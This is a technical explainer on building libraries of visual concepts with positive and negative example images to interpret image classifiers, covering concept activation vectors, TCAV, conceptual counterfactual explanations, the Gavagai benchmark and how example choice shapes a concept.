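# Building a library of visual concepts, with positive and negative example images, to explain neural network predictions

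## What a concept library is and how it explains a prediction

A concept library is a collection of visual concepts that people can name and recognise, such as stripes, snow or blur. Each concept comes with positive example images, which show it, and negative example images, which provide contrast. Researchers use these libraries to find out what an image classifier responds to and why it got a particular picture wrong. The examples let them find how the numbers inside a trained network represent a concept such as stripes, then measure how the network's output changes with more or less of that concept.

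### Classifiers, layers and activations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each of its classes, such as zebra, cab and cucumber. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The classifier computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called its activations. In ResNet18, a small standard network common in this literature, the last layer before the class scores has 512 activations, so every picture becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Nobody chooses what the activations stand for, because training only adjusts the network to make its class scores fit the labels.

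A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total exceeds a threshold and the other if it does not. This divides the input space in two with a flat boundary, and the list of weights, treated as a vector, points at right angles to that boundary. Concept methods apply a linear classifier to activations, usually a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap on either side.

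### What a heatmap leaves open

The most familiar way to explain a classifier's prediction is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much the class score depends on it. A heatmap shows which location matters, but not which property at that location. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat because its training pictures showed cats on beds. The heatmap highlights a region, but a viewer cannot tell whether the whiteness, the wrinkled texture or an item such as a pillow caused the mistake.

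Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that each heatmap covers a single picture, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general has to go through the maps by hand, and that viewers cannot ask about a concept they choose themselves. To test how well people read heatmaps, they wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how reliable the captions were, and trained four networks on the results. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly whether it relied on the picture or the caption. When 50 online workers judged this from heatmaps, they correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test exposes a real problem, but the task was artificial and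 covered only two heatmap methods, so it does not settle how useful heatmaps are in general.

### The library and the bank

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, assembled a library of 170 concepts for everyday photographs. It contains objects (mirror, person), settings (street, snow), textures (stripes, metal) and image qualities (blurriness, greenness). By default each concept has 100 positive images that show it and 100 negative images that lack it. Many of the concepts come from Broden, an existing collection of images with concept labels. The full list is untidy. It includes parts such as paw, eyebrow and handlebar as well as whole objects such as airplane, has both bed and bedclothes, and lists "door frame" and "doorframe" as separate entries.

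A concept library consists of concept names and example images, and is not tied to a particular model. A concept bank is the set of vectors, one for each concept, that a researcher gets by running those images through one layer of one network. A different network or layer requires a new bank, but the library can stay the same. For example, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reused the 170 concepts and learned new vectors for another network. Researchers use these terms loosely, though, and Wu and colleagues formally define a "concept bank" as pairing each concept with its images, which makes it a library in the terms used here.

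Most concept methods examine a classifier after training, but concepts can also be part of its design. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of concepts for an image, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this design for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model for knee x-rays scores ten clinical variables, including bone spurs, before it grades the severity of arthritis, so a radiologist can correct a wrong score and see how the grade changes.

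### From two sets of images to a direction

To turn pictures of stripes into a vector, a researcher runs the positive and negative examples through the network up to the chosen layer. Each picture's activations at that layer define a point. If the activations carry information about stripes, the positive and negative points lie in different regions. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the positive side.

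There is an even simpler recipe, which needs no classifier:

CAV = (mean activation of the positives) − (mean activation of the negatives)

Researchers usually rescale the result to length 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for pictures without stripes. The difference is (2, 0), so the unit CAV is (1, 0). In this layer, the first activation is higher on average for striped pictures, while the second has the same average with or without stripes.

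A linear classifier finds the weighting of activations that best predicts whether the concept is present. The difference of means instead measures how much each activation changes, on average, when the concept goes from absent to present. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show this by reversing the prediction and regressing each activation on the concept label. The slope is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label, which for a yes-or-no label equals the mean activation on positive examples minus the mean on negative examples.

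The two directions are often close, but they differ when the activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the example, the means could stay the same while both activations rise and fall together within each set, perhaps because both respond to bright light. If each activation has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and the clouds are bell-shaped, the best linear classifier has its normal along (2, −1) instead of (1, 0). Subtracting half of the second activation cancels some of the shared noise in the first, which helps to tell the sets apart, but the normal no longer points in the direction in which stripes shift a picture's activations.

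Pahde and colleagues checked this in networks where they knew the true direction because they had inserted the concept themselves: a timestamp on skin photographs, extra brightness in hand x-rays, or particular parts on synthetic birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, the difference of means lay closer to the true direction, while the classifier better separated pictures with the concept from those without it. They therefore recommend the difference of means for measuring a concept's effect and consider a classifier better for detecting its presence. *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept-based heatmaps, uses the difference of means and cites earlier work that found it more robust to perturbations.

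### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

A CAV by itself shows at most that a layer encodes a concept. The network may make no use of it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of the field, note the same risk for classifiers that researchers train on activations generally: what such a classifier detects may be a mere correlation. To test for use, Kim and colleagues nudge the activations along the CAV and watch the class score. Write f(x) for the activations of picture x at the chosen layer, h(a) for the score of the class that the rest of the network computes from activations a, and v for the unit CAV. The conceptual sensitivity is

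S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the class score rises with each activation. If the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1) for some picture and the CAV for stripes is (1, 0), the score's sensitivity to stripes is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, so a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the score by about 0.02.

The choice of recipe can reverse the result, even with the same network and example pictures. If a class's gradient is (1, 3), its sensitivity along the difference of means, (1, 0), is 1, so stripes count in favour of the class. Along the tilted classifier direction, (2, −1) rescaled to length 1, the sensitivity is about −0.45, so stripes count against it.

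Sensitivity belongs to a single picture. For a whole class, Kim and colleagues count signs, in a procedure named TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors:

TCAV score = (number of pictures of the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures of the class)

If 8 of 10 zebra pictures have positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.8. A value near 1 means that the concept raises the class score for most pictures, a value near 0 means that it lowers the class score for most pictures, and 0.5 is neutral. The sign of the sensitivity can differ between pictures of one class because the layers above the chosen one are usually nonlinear, so the gradient varies between pictures. If there is only a single linear layer above, the gradient is the same for every picture and the score can only be 0 or 1.

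In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on caption-free pictures, which people had been unable to judge from the heatmaps. Pahde and colleagues ran another check with known answers, using ten generated classes of synthetic birds. Each class was recognisable only by one part, such as a wing or a beak, so a network had to use that part. In two of the three networks, difference-of-means CAVs gave the decisive parts the most extreme scores possible, while CAVs from classifiers did not. In the third network, all versions produced those scores.

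The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.001 weighs as much as 2, and exactly zero counts the same as a negative value. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows why this causes the most trouble for borderline concepts. More example images make the CAV more stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found on census data that the variance of a difference-of-means CAV falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. But when the true sensitivity is near zero, even a tiny remaining variation is enough to flip the sign, so the score can stay as random as a coin toss however many images are used. *α-TCAV* replaces the hard count with a graded one in which a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half. The original method guards against chance results by repeating runs with different random negatives and applying a significance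 test. Neither remedy stops a concept's score from absorbing the contribution of other concepts that tend to occur with it, a problem identified in *ICON decomposition* (2026).

### How a conceptual counterfactual explains one mistake

Abid and colleagues built their library to explain why a model misclassified a particular picture, whereas TCAV describes a class. Their method, the conceptual counterfactual explanation (CCE), looks for a small set of concepts that would have to be stronger or weaker for the model to classify the picture correctly. In their example, a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog, and CCE's explanation is that more stripes and fewer polka dots would correct the prediction.

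The concept bank for CCE holds an SVM's unit vector and its intercept for each concept, so it can both detect a concept and move along it. (Two of the 170 concepts dropped out because their SVMs were too inaccurate.) Each vector is then stretched so that one unit of weight equals the largest amount of the concept in the examples. For a given mistake the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the picture's activations b(x) at the layer before the class scores.
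2. Measure how far the picture lies on the positive or negative side of each concept's boundary.
3. Set limits for each concept's weight. A concept that is already present cannot be added, and one that is absent cannot be removed. No addition may exceed the largest amount in the examples, and a similar limit applies to removals.
4. Starting from an initial set of weights w, add the weighted sum of concept vectors to b(x), compute the new class scores, and adjust w by a small gradient step so that the correct class becomes more probable.
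5. Push any weight that has overstepped its limit back to it, and repeat from step 4 until the weights settle.

In symbols, with C for the stretched concept vectors, t for the part of the network above the layer and y for the correct class, the search minimises

L(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂, subject to w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max

L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The |w|₁ term drives most weights towards zero, so the user gets a short list of concepts. The default settings are α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. As an example of the limits on the weights, suppose the strongest stripes in the examples lie 4 units beyond the boundary and the zebra picture lies at −1. Its stripes weight must then stay between 0 and (4 − (−1)) / 4 = 1.25, and a weight of 1.25 takes the picture exactly to the 4-unit maximum.

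The limits keep the explanation from suggesting concepts that are already in the picture. Abid and colleagues trained a model on dogs pictured either with water or on a bed. A simpler variant, which tries each concept separately and ignores the limits, attributed the error to the lack of both water and a bed, even for a dog that was visibly in water. With the limits, the score for water dropped.

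The formula rewards a corrected prediction but does not guarantee one, because the penalties can outweigh the reward. The edit is made to the network's activations, not the image, so a real zebra with bolder stripes might not produce the edited activations. Some evidence suggests that scores do follow changes in pixels. When the researchers gradually removed the colour from 25 photographs of Granny Smith apples, the average score for adding greenness rose as the network lost confidence in the right answer, although a few of the apples did not follow the trend.

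### The test on 20 models

To test whether CCE names the right concepts, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers with known faults. They used pictures of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, with 750 images each, and for each classifier they showed one class only with a particular object or setting, such as dogs in snow or cats with a keyboard. The models often learned this object or setting, called a confounder, in place of the animal. The dog-and-snow model recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs elsewhere. The researchers then ran CCE on 50 misclassified pictures per model, all without the confounder, and counted how often the confounder was among the top three concepts.

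| Method | Planted concept in top three | Average of median ranks |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on a model without the planted fault | 4% | 32.3 |
| Three concepts at random | 2% | 82.65 |
| Conceptual sensitivity of the single picture | 0.3% | 76.5 |

Across the 20 models, the figure for CCE ranged from 70% (dogs on grass) to 100%. When the fault was milder, CCE still found the companion in a majority of the scenarios once about 20% of the class's training images contained it.

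The comparison with CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method by Akula and colleagues, deserves less weight than the 22-point gap suggests. The published code did not include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version, with a different solver and without CoCoX's separate concept sets for each class. Searching all concepts jointly gave a higher average score than searching them one at a time, but it did better on only six of the 20 models, worse on seven and equally well on seven. Much of the difference in the averages comes from one model, dogs with chairs, where the joint search scored 98% and the one-at-a-time search scored 36%.

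The model without a planted fault is the most informative comparison, because it shows that CCE does not recommend snow for every dog. But on that model CCE still put water in the top three for 66% of the birds and horse for 50% of the dogs. (The individual results average nearly 7%, a little above the 4% in the summary.) An ordinary classifier may already rely on water to recognise birds, or CCE may tend to suggest it. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

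A concept's place in the top three also doesn't prove that it caused the mistake. The model whose training images showed elephants only with buildings recognised 82% of elephants with a building and 72% of those without, so many of its errors would probably have happened anyway. CCE named building in all of them, which is a legitimate answer to what would help the model but a weaker explanation of what went wrong.

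The setting was also favourable because the researchers trained only the final classification layer of ResNet18. The planted fault could therefore only be in the weights that connect a fixed set of activations to the classes, just above the layer that contains the concept vectors. A fault that had changed the earlier layers might be harder to find.

Most important, every planted concept was in the library. The test therefore shows that CCE can pick the right concept out of about 170 candidates, but leaves open whether it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to include. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in training data and tried several explanation methods, including TCAV but not CCE. When the user knew what to test for, TCAV could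 confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes, but it did less well with blur. When the user did not know, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault, and a study with 200 participants had the same result. CCE tries the whole library at once, so the user does not have to guess the right concept, but someone must still have included it. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted concept, CCE could at best return related ones.

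## What a set of example images defines

To add a concept to a library, a researcher chooses a name and collects two sets of pictures, one of positive examples and one of negative examples. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, call such concepts empirical because the examples define them only indirectly. The researcher does not have to write a definition, but the same pictures usually fit several concepts and do not show which one the researcher meant.

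### Word, idea, images and direction

People use "the concept of stripes" to mean the word, the idea in someone's mind, the set of example images, or the direction that a researcher computes from those images in a network's activations. Any of these can fail to match the next.

A word can have several meanings. "House" may mean a building, a television drama, a genre of dance music or a chamber of the US Congress. Tětková and colleagues therefore have users pick a meaning from a knowledge graph, a database of things and their relations, before collecting pictures. The images can still be narrower than the idea, as when a researcher thinks of stripes as a pattern on any surface but collects mostly pictures of zebras. One set of images can also yield several directions, since a linear classifier and a difference of means may give different ones and each layer has its own activations.

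When a conceptual counterfactual explanation includes "more stripes", the user reads the word "stripes", but the method uses only a direction computed from the example images. The explanation is right only if the images match the word and the direction captures the concept they show.

### The gavagai problem

The gap between examples and ideas is an old problem in the philosophy of language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of a completely unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how the translator then asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when a rabbit of another colour appears and disagrees when an owl does.

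The translator now has two positive examples and a negative one, which rule out "animal" and the first rabbit's colour as meanings. But "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in a rabbit's life" all still fit the examples, because wherever one of these is present, the others are too. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

If two ideas apply to exactly the same pictures, both inside and outside the collection, they produce the same labels and therefore the same vector, so choosing between them doesn't affect the calculation. Ambiguity is harmful when two properties coincide in the collected pictures but not elsewhere. For example, "striped" and "animal" both apply to every picture in a set of zebras, but many other pictures fit only one.

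### How examples eliminate candidates

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, give this second kind of ambiguity a formal treatment. Let V(I) be the set of visual attributes in image I, and let a concept be a nonempty set of attributes A. The image shows the concept if it has all of them:

I shows the concept if and only if A ⊆ V(I)

After the first positive image, every nonempty subset of its attributes is a candidate concept. An image with n attributes gives 2ⁿ − 1 candidates, or 7 for three attributes and more than a million for twenty. A negative image rules out every candidate whose attributes all appear in it. Another positive image rules out every candidate that includes an attribute missing from that image.

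Take a wooden toy cat with painted stripes as the first positive:

| Evidence so far | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|
| Positive: striped wooden cat | cat; wood; stripes; cat + wood; cat + stripes; wood + stripes; cat + wood + stripes |
| Add a negative: striped wooden bowl | cat; cat + wood; cat + stripes; cat + wood + stripes |
| Add a positive: plain plush cat | cat |

The bowl shares the wood and the stripes, so it removes three candidates. The four that remain all include the cat shape, but the bowl doesn't determine whether a cat also has to be wooden or striped. The plush cat rules out both requirements. It would have been enough without the bowl here, because the two cats share only the cat shape, but real positives usually have more in common.

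Positive examples rule out concepts that are too narrow, and negative examples rule out concepts that are too broad. Suppose the intended concept is "cat". A positive image of a cat without stripes rules out the narrower concept "striped cat". No correctly labelled negative can do this, because it would have to show a striped cat, and every striped cat is a cat. Now suppose the intended concept is "striped cat". A negative image of something striped that isn't a cat rules out the broader concept "striped". No positive can do this, because every positive has stripes.

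If a library's positive examples for "stripes" are all zebras, and its negative examples are street scenes without animals or stripes, the images are consistent with "striped", "animal" and "striped animal". Adding a plain brown horse to the negatives rules out "animal", but only a positive example that is striped and not an animal, such as a striped shirt, rules out "striped animal".

### The Gavagai Benchmark

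Ogata and colleagues built the Gavagai Benchmark to test whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, can carry out this elimination. They used an image generator to make 1,600 pictures of animals, each combining one of eight body shapes, one of five surface textures and one of five patterns, such as a horse with snake scales and cow patches. After human checks, 1,103 remained.

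In each test, a model gets one positive example image, one to five negative ones, and a new picture to label. The researchers reuse the positive and the new pictures in three versions of the test, changing only the negatives. If the positive shows a horse with scales and patches, and the negatives share its scales and patches, the concept is the horse shape. If the negatives share its shape and patches instead, the concept is the scales. Two of every eight new pictures show the concept, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative pictures. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

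| System and information | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, with hint | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with hint | 0.89 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, labelled examples only | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, labelled examples only | 0.71 |
| Best open-weight model (Gemma 4 31B), with hint | 0.67 |
| Three image encoders | about 0.61 |
| Open-weight models with only the positive or only the negatives, with hint | at most 0.58 |

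The hint was that the pictures vary in shape, texture and pattern and that exactly one attribute decides the label. Some of the drop without it is not due to model error, because the examples rule out combinations such as "horse with scales" only if the concept must be a single attribute. Ogata and colleagues tested the two parts of the hint separately on six open-weight models, but not on the two commercial ones. Gemma 4 31B benefited from the names of the three kinds of attribute, and Qwen3-VL 32B from both parts. Both parts of the hint describe what kind of property the concept is, which a library's pictures leave out.

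The results for positives or negatives alone come only from open-weight models, most of which scored close to chance even with both. The larger models' results are more informative. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.67 with both kinds of example, 0.57 with the positive alone and 0.58 with the negatives alone.

Knowing the correct attributes was often not enough for the models to find the rule. When the researchers replaced the pictures with accurate written lists of attributes, ten of the 16 open-weight models still scored between 0.46 and 0.69, although nearly all 16 could apply the rule almost perfectly once they had it.

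### The same ambiguity in a concept vector

The same candidates are available to a linear classifier on activations, which can use any property that differs between the positive and negative images. It doesn't list the candidates or rule any out. If the positives are all zebras and the negatives are all streets, activations that respond to animals separate the groups just as well as activations that respond to stripes, and the classifier will generally use both.

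The difference of means shows this most clearly. As a simplification, suppose each attribute j shifts the activations by a fixed vector uⱼ whenever it is present. If a share pⱼ of the positives and a share qⱼ of the negatives have that attribute, then

CAV = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) uⱼ

Suppose all the positive images and none of the negative images have stripes, while 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives show an animal. The resulting vector is u(stripes) + 0.7 u(animal), where 0.7 is the difference between 80% and 10%. A network that responds only to animals could appear sensitive to stripes.

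A single counterexample also has much less effect here than in logic. One plain horse among 100 negatives rules out "animal" as the concept, but in the formula it lowers the weight on the animal direction by only 0.01. A support vector machine can give such a picture more influence, but the usual version also allows a few points on the wrong side of the boundary.

The image encoders in the benchmark come close to a direct test of this. An encoder turns a picture into a vector, and Ogata and colleagues counted a new picture as positive if its vector was more similar to the positive example's vector than to the negative examples' vectors on average. With all vectors scaled to length 1, this is the same as checking whether the new vector has a positive dot product with the positive vector minus the mean of the negative vectors, which is a difference of means with a single positive example. The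 rule scored 0.70 to 0.75 when the concept was a shape but only 0.54 to 0.55 when it was a pattern, so the encoders' emphasis on shape largely overrode the evidence in the examples. These scores are weak evidence of how accurate the vectors from a library with 100 positives would be, because using that many pictures averages out many accidents of pose and background. But adding pictures does not remove a property that most of the positives share and most of the negatives lack.

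Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement*, describe an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which this kind of overlap made TCAV scores misleading. The pictures showed vertical or horizontal lines, and colour was correlated with orientation, for example red with vertical and green with horizontal. The model had learned to recognise orientation, but colour also received a high TCAV score.

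### Kinds of concept

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) lists several definitions in use: a feature that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision, a notion that language can describe, a meaningful region of an image, and a logical predicate with relations to other predicates. The first does not suit a library, because the library is used to find out which concepts matter to the model. Defining a concept as an image region leaves out blur, which can affect a whole picture. Defining it as a notion that language can describe covers the most cases, including combinations such as "fluffy ear".

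For someone labelling images, it helps to sort concepts by what decides whether a picture shows them:

| Kind | Examples | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Object | mirror, car | whether such a thing is visible |
| Part | paw, handlebar | whether that piece is visible, with or without the rest |
| Material | metal, wood | what a surface consists of |
| Texture or pattern | stripes, polka dots | how a surface varies from place to place |
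| Colour | greenness | which hue appears, where, and how much of it |
| Scene | street, kitchen | the setting of the picture as a whole |
| Image quality | blurriness | how the camera or later processing affected the picture |
| Abstract or social | CEO | facts that the picture may not contain |

Some concepts fit more than one row. Vinyl flooring with a printed grain has the pattern of wood but not the material, and a network that receives only pixels may be unable to tell it from real wood.

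"Striped" can describe a pattern or a thing that has it. A close-up of striped cloth is an ideal positive example of the pattern. If the word means a thing with stripes, a street photograph in which one distant pedestrian wears a striped shirt is also an ideal positive, although stripes cover a tiny part of the image. Images chosen for the two meanings will differ and may produce different vectors. Whoever chooses them also has to decide whether to count a lawn with striped shadows from a fence, since the lawn itself is not striped.

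"Blurry" describes a picture as a whole, whatever its subject, but a picture can be only partly blurred. A portrait, for example, may have a sharp face in front of a blurred background. The researcher has to decide whether such a picture counts as a positive example and how much blur is enough. Strong blur also removes fine texture and small parts, so blurred positives differ from sharp negatives in those too.

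"Dark skin" can refer to a colour or a social category, and the colour of skin in a photo also depends on lighting and exposure. Sorting faces by pixel brightness, by a viewer's judgement of skin tone, and by how the people describe themselves would therefore produce three different sets. If the negatives are random pictures, most of them without people, the vector will largely represent the presence of a person rather than skin colour.

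"CEO" is even harder to define with images, because no set of visible attributes makes someone the head of a company. A set of CEO photographs defines at most what those people and photographs have in common, perhaps suits, offices and a certain age or gender. Kim and colleagues nevertheless learned a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort other pictures. "Person in a business suit" might be a more accurate name for the concept, and someone can check whether a picture fits it by looking.

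### Coarse and fine concepts

A concept can be of the right kind and still be too broad or too narrow. The negatives strongly affect how specific it is. In a second part of the Gavagai Benchmark, which uses photographs of 297 newly described species, one test contrasts a frog with a loach, a turtle and an anglerfish. These examples fit "frog" as well as they fit the particular species. Negatives from the same genus require much finer distinctions and make the task harder. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.98 when the negatives shared only the animal's phylum and 0.76 when they shared its genus.

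A broad concept can combine features whose opposite effects cancel out. If half the positives for "patterned" are striped, half are dotted, and all three concepts use the same negatives, the difference-of-means vector for "patterned" before rescaling is the average of the vectors for stripes and dots. The misclassified zebra described earlier needed more stripes and fewer polka dots. If stripes raise the zebra score by 1 and dots lower it by 1, the sensitivity to "patterned" is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so a library with only the broad concept would miss both effects.

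"Patterned" also shows a limit of the formal scheme, which defines a concept as a list of attributes that must all be present. A striped picture and a dotted one may share neither stripes nor dots. They have an attribute in common only if "patterned" is itself one of the attributes available, so whoever chooses those attributes has already chosen a level of detail.

In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) merged the labels for patches, spots and stripes in a set of animal photographs into "patterned", and those for apples, pears and other items in computer-generated kitchens into "fruit". After training a model on the broad labels, they searched its internal representation of each group for finer features and trained a second model on what they found. For the features they could match to the withheld fine labels, the second model scored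 a picture with the concept above one without it about 88% of the time on average, in both datasets. They counted only matches above 70%, so the result shows that a network can keep some distinctions that its labels omit, but not how many it loses.

When a library includes both broad and narrow concepts, their labels must be consistent. A spotted cow, for example, is a negative for "stripes" but a positive for "patterned". *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often a model's active concepts are consistent in this way. For instance, "building" should be active whenever "school" is. Under the tightest limit on the number of active concepts, the new model was more than twice as consistent as a comparison model, which must therefore have missed the broader concept in more than half the cases where the narrower one was active.

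### What "human-interpretable" requires

Researchers who develop concept methods often call their concepts human-interpretable without testing whether they are. Three requirements make the term precise: people can name the concept, they agree on which pictures show it, and they can recognise it in new pictures. People can name the concept "CEO", for example, but they can't recognise it in new pictures. All three requirements concern people, so a concept can meet them even if a given network doesn't represent it.

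It is easier to name a concept than to name it accurately. Hill and colleagues named the finer concepts they found in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by automatically choosing the best match from 20,000 common words. They then questioned 20 volunteers, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family. The volunteers accepted the name as an example of the broader concept, or as the same thing, in 68% of answers, compared with 4% for random words. They agreed that a picture assigned to the concept showed what was named in only 55% of answers, compared with 1% for random pictures, so the names were informative but far from reliable.

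Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested recognition on a much larger scale, with more than 25,000 online participants. Participants saw ten pictures from a group that one of two networks had formed without labels, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another version, a short description replaced the ten pictures.

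For ordinary ImageNet categories, people were right 99% of the time when shown pictures and 96% when given the category's name. They did almost as well on many groups that matched no single category, with 96% to 100% from pictures and 94% to 98% from descriptions. So a concept can be interpretable even if no existing dataset has a label for it.

Descriptions sometimes worked better than example images. For one network's most mixed groups, many of them made up of blurry or grainy photographs, people were 72% accurate with the ten examples and 84% accurate with a description. People who read "low quality photo" know to ignore the subject, which isn't clear from ten poor photographs of different things.

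These high scores came from comparisons with random pictures. When the wrong option came from the most similar other group, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. Agreement between participants also fell, to between 0.07 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Laina and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of groups. The networks split the pictures into 3,000, three times the number of ImageNet categories, so some of the divisions may be too fine for anyone to see. Comparisons with random pictures can also hide misunderstandings. Someone who thinks a group of beach volleyball pictures means "volleyball" will pick correctly against a random photograph, and will make a detectable mistake only when the other option is an indoor match.

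## Positive examples: sources, number and variety

A researcher can take positive examples from a dataset with concept labels, search for them online, cut them out of larger pictures, alter ordinary photographs, or generate new images from a text prompt. These sources differ in cost, in the concepts they cover, and in what the pictures have in common besides the concept.

### Labelled datasets

Many of the concepts in the library for conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE) come from Broden, a combination of several datasets in which people marked what each region of a picture shows. ADE20K and Pascal-Context cover objects and scenery, Pascal-Part covers parts such as paws and handlebars, and OpenSurfaces covers materials. Broden also includes the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 120 photographs for each pattern, such as striped, dotted or honeycombed.

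Positive examples take almost no effort to collect if a dataset already has the right label. But Tětková and colleagues point out that such datasets cover a limited range of concepts, and that new labels are expensive, especially when people disagree about what the concept means. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) also describes concept-labelled image sets as costly and subjective.

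A label usually records only that something is visible. A photograph labeled "headboard" tends to show a whole bedroom, so a concept vector computed from such photographs will also reflect beds, pillows and walls if the negative examples lack them.

Two sets of pictures for the same concept can produce classifiers of different accuracy. CCE's library accidentally includes both "door frame" and "doorframe", and Abid and colleagues report that the first classifier was right on 96% of held-out pictures and the second on 86%. The held-out sets were probably small, so chance may explain part of the gap.

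### Search engines and stray pictures

An image search can supply examples of almost any concept that has a name. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) collected 30 pictures per concept this way for *Visual-TCAV*, a method that scores a concept's contribution to a prediction and shows where in the picture the network detects it. But the search engine's ranking and the researcher's taste both shape the set. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023) warns that hand-collected sets can give diverging vectors for the same concept and can unintentionally mix several concepts.

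A search also returns some pictures that don't show the concept. De Santis and colleagues tested how carefully an analyst has to remove these by adding random pictures to their positives for "striped" and "steeple". Even when they added 30 random pictures to 30 genuine ones, the importance scores rose only slightly.

The difference of means explains why. Let m₊ be the mean activation of the genuine positives and m₋ that of the negatives, which here are also random pictures. If a share r of the supposed positives are random strays, then on average

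CAV = (1 − r)m₊ + r m₋ − m₋ = (1 − r)(m₊ − m₋)

The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. With half the set made up of strays, it is half as long, and rescaling it to length 1 removes even that difference. (In a small set, the particular strays still add some noise.)

This protection covers only stray images that resemble the negatives. If a search for "house" also returns posters for the television drama, the posters share faces and lettering, and the vector shifts towards those features. A few unrelated wrong pictures therefore matter much less than a recurring kind of wrong picture.

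### Crops and patches

With a dataset that marks regions, a researcher can cut out the headboard and discard the rest of the bedroom image. This removes much of the context but adds distortions. A small cut-out has to be enlarged to fit the network's input, which makes it blurry and shows the object at an unusual scale. Keeping the picture's size and blanking out everything else gives all the positives a sharp artificial outline. A classifier can use the blur or the outline to separate positives from negatives unless the negatives have it too.

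Colours present a similar choice. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, note that either patches of plain colour or coloured objects can define a colour. For their experiments on ImageNet photographs they used patches with random noise added, which contain no objects but look nothing like the photographs the network learned from. They also describe finding natural examples of red by taking the 100 pictures with the highest intensity in the red channel. Applied literally, this rule would also select snow scenes and overexposed photographs, because a white pixel has as much red in it as a pure red one. It would be better to measure how far red exceeds green and blue.

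### Altered copies of ordinary photographs

Software can make the positive examples for image qualities such as blur. When Abid and colleagues applied CCE to a classifier of skin conditions, they started with 25 photographs per concept and used a standard image-corruption program to produce copies with defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, or changed brightness or contrast. For "zoom", they cropped each picture to a quarter of its height and width. CCE then attributed one misclassification to blur and another to the picture being taken from too far away, and a dermatologist found the explanations plausible.

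Altered copies are easy to make, and the researcher knows exactly what was done to each one. The program offers several strengths for each effect, and the researchers chose level 2 or 3. But the resulting concept is the program's version of blur at that strength, which may differ from blur caused by a shaky hand or a dirty lens. An alteration can also change other properties of the image. For example, cropping to a quarter of the height and width keeps only a sixteenth of the pixels, so the "zoomed" positives are also less sharp unless the original is large.

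This approach works for properties that software can add without changing the rest of the picture. Textures are harder to add convincingly. Pfau and colleagues did it for clothing by replacing the surfaces of garments in small fashion pictures with stripes, spirals, dots or zigzags. No method this simple would turn a photograph of a kitchen into one of a street.

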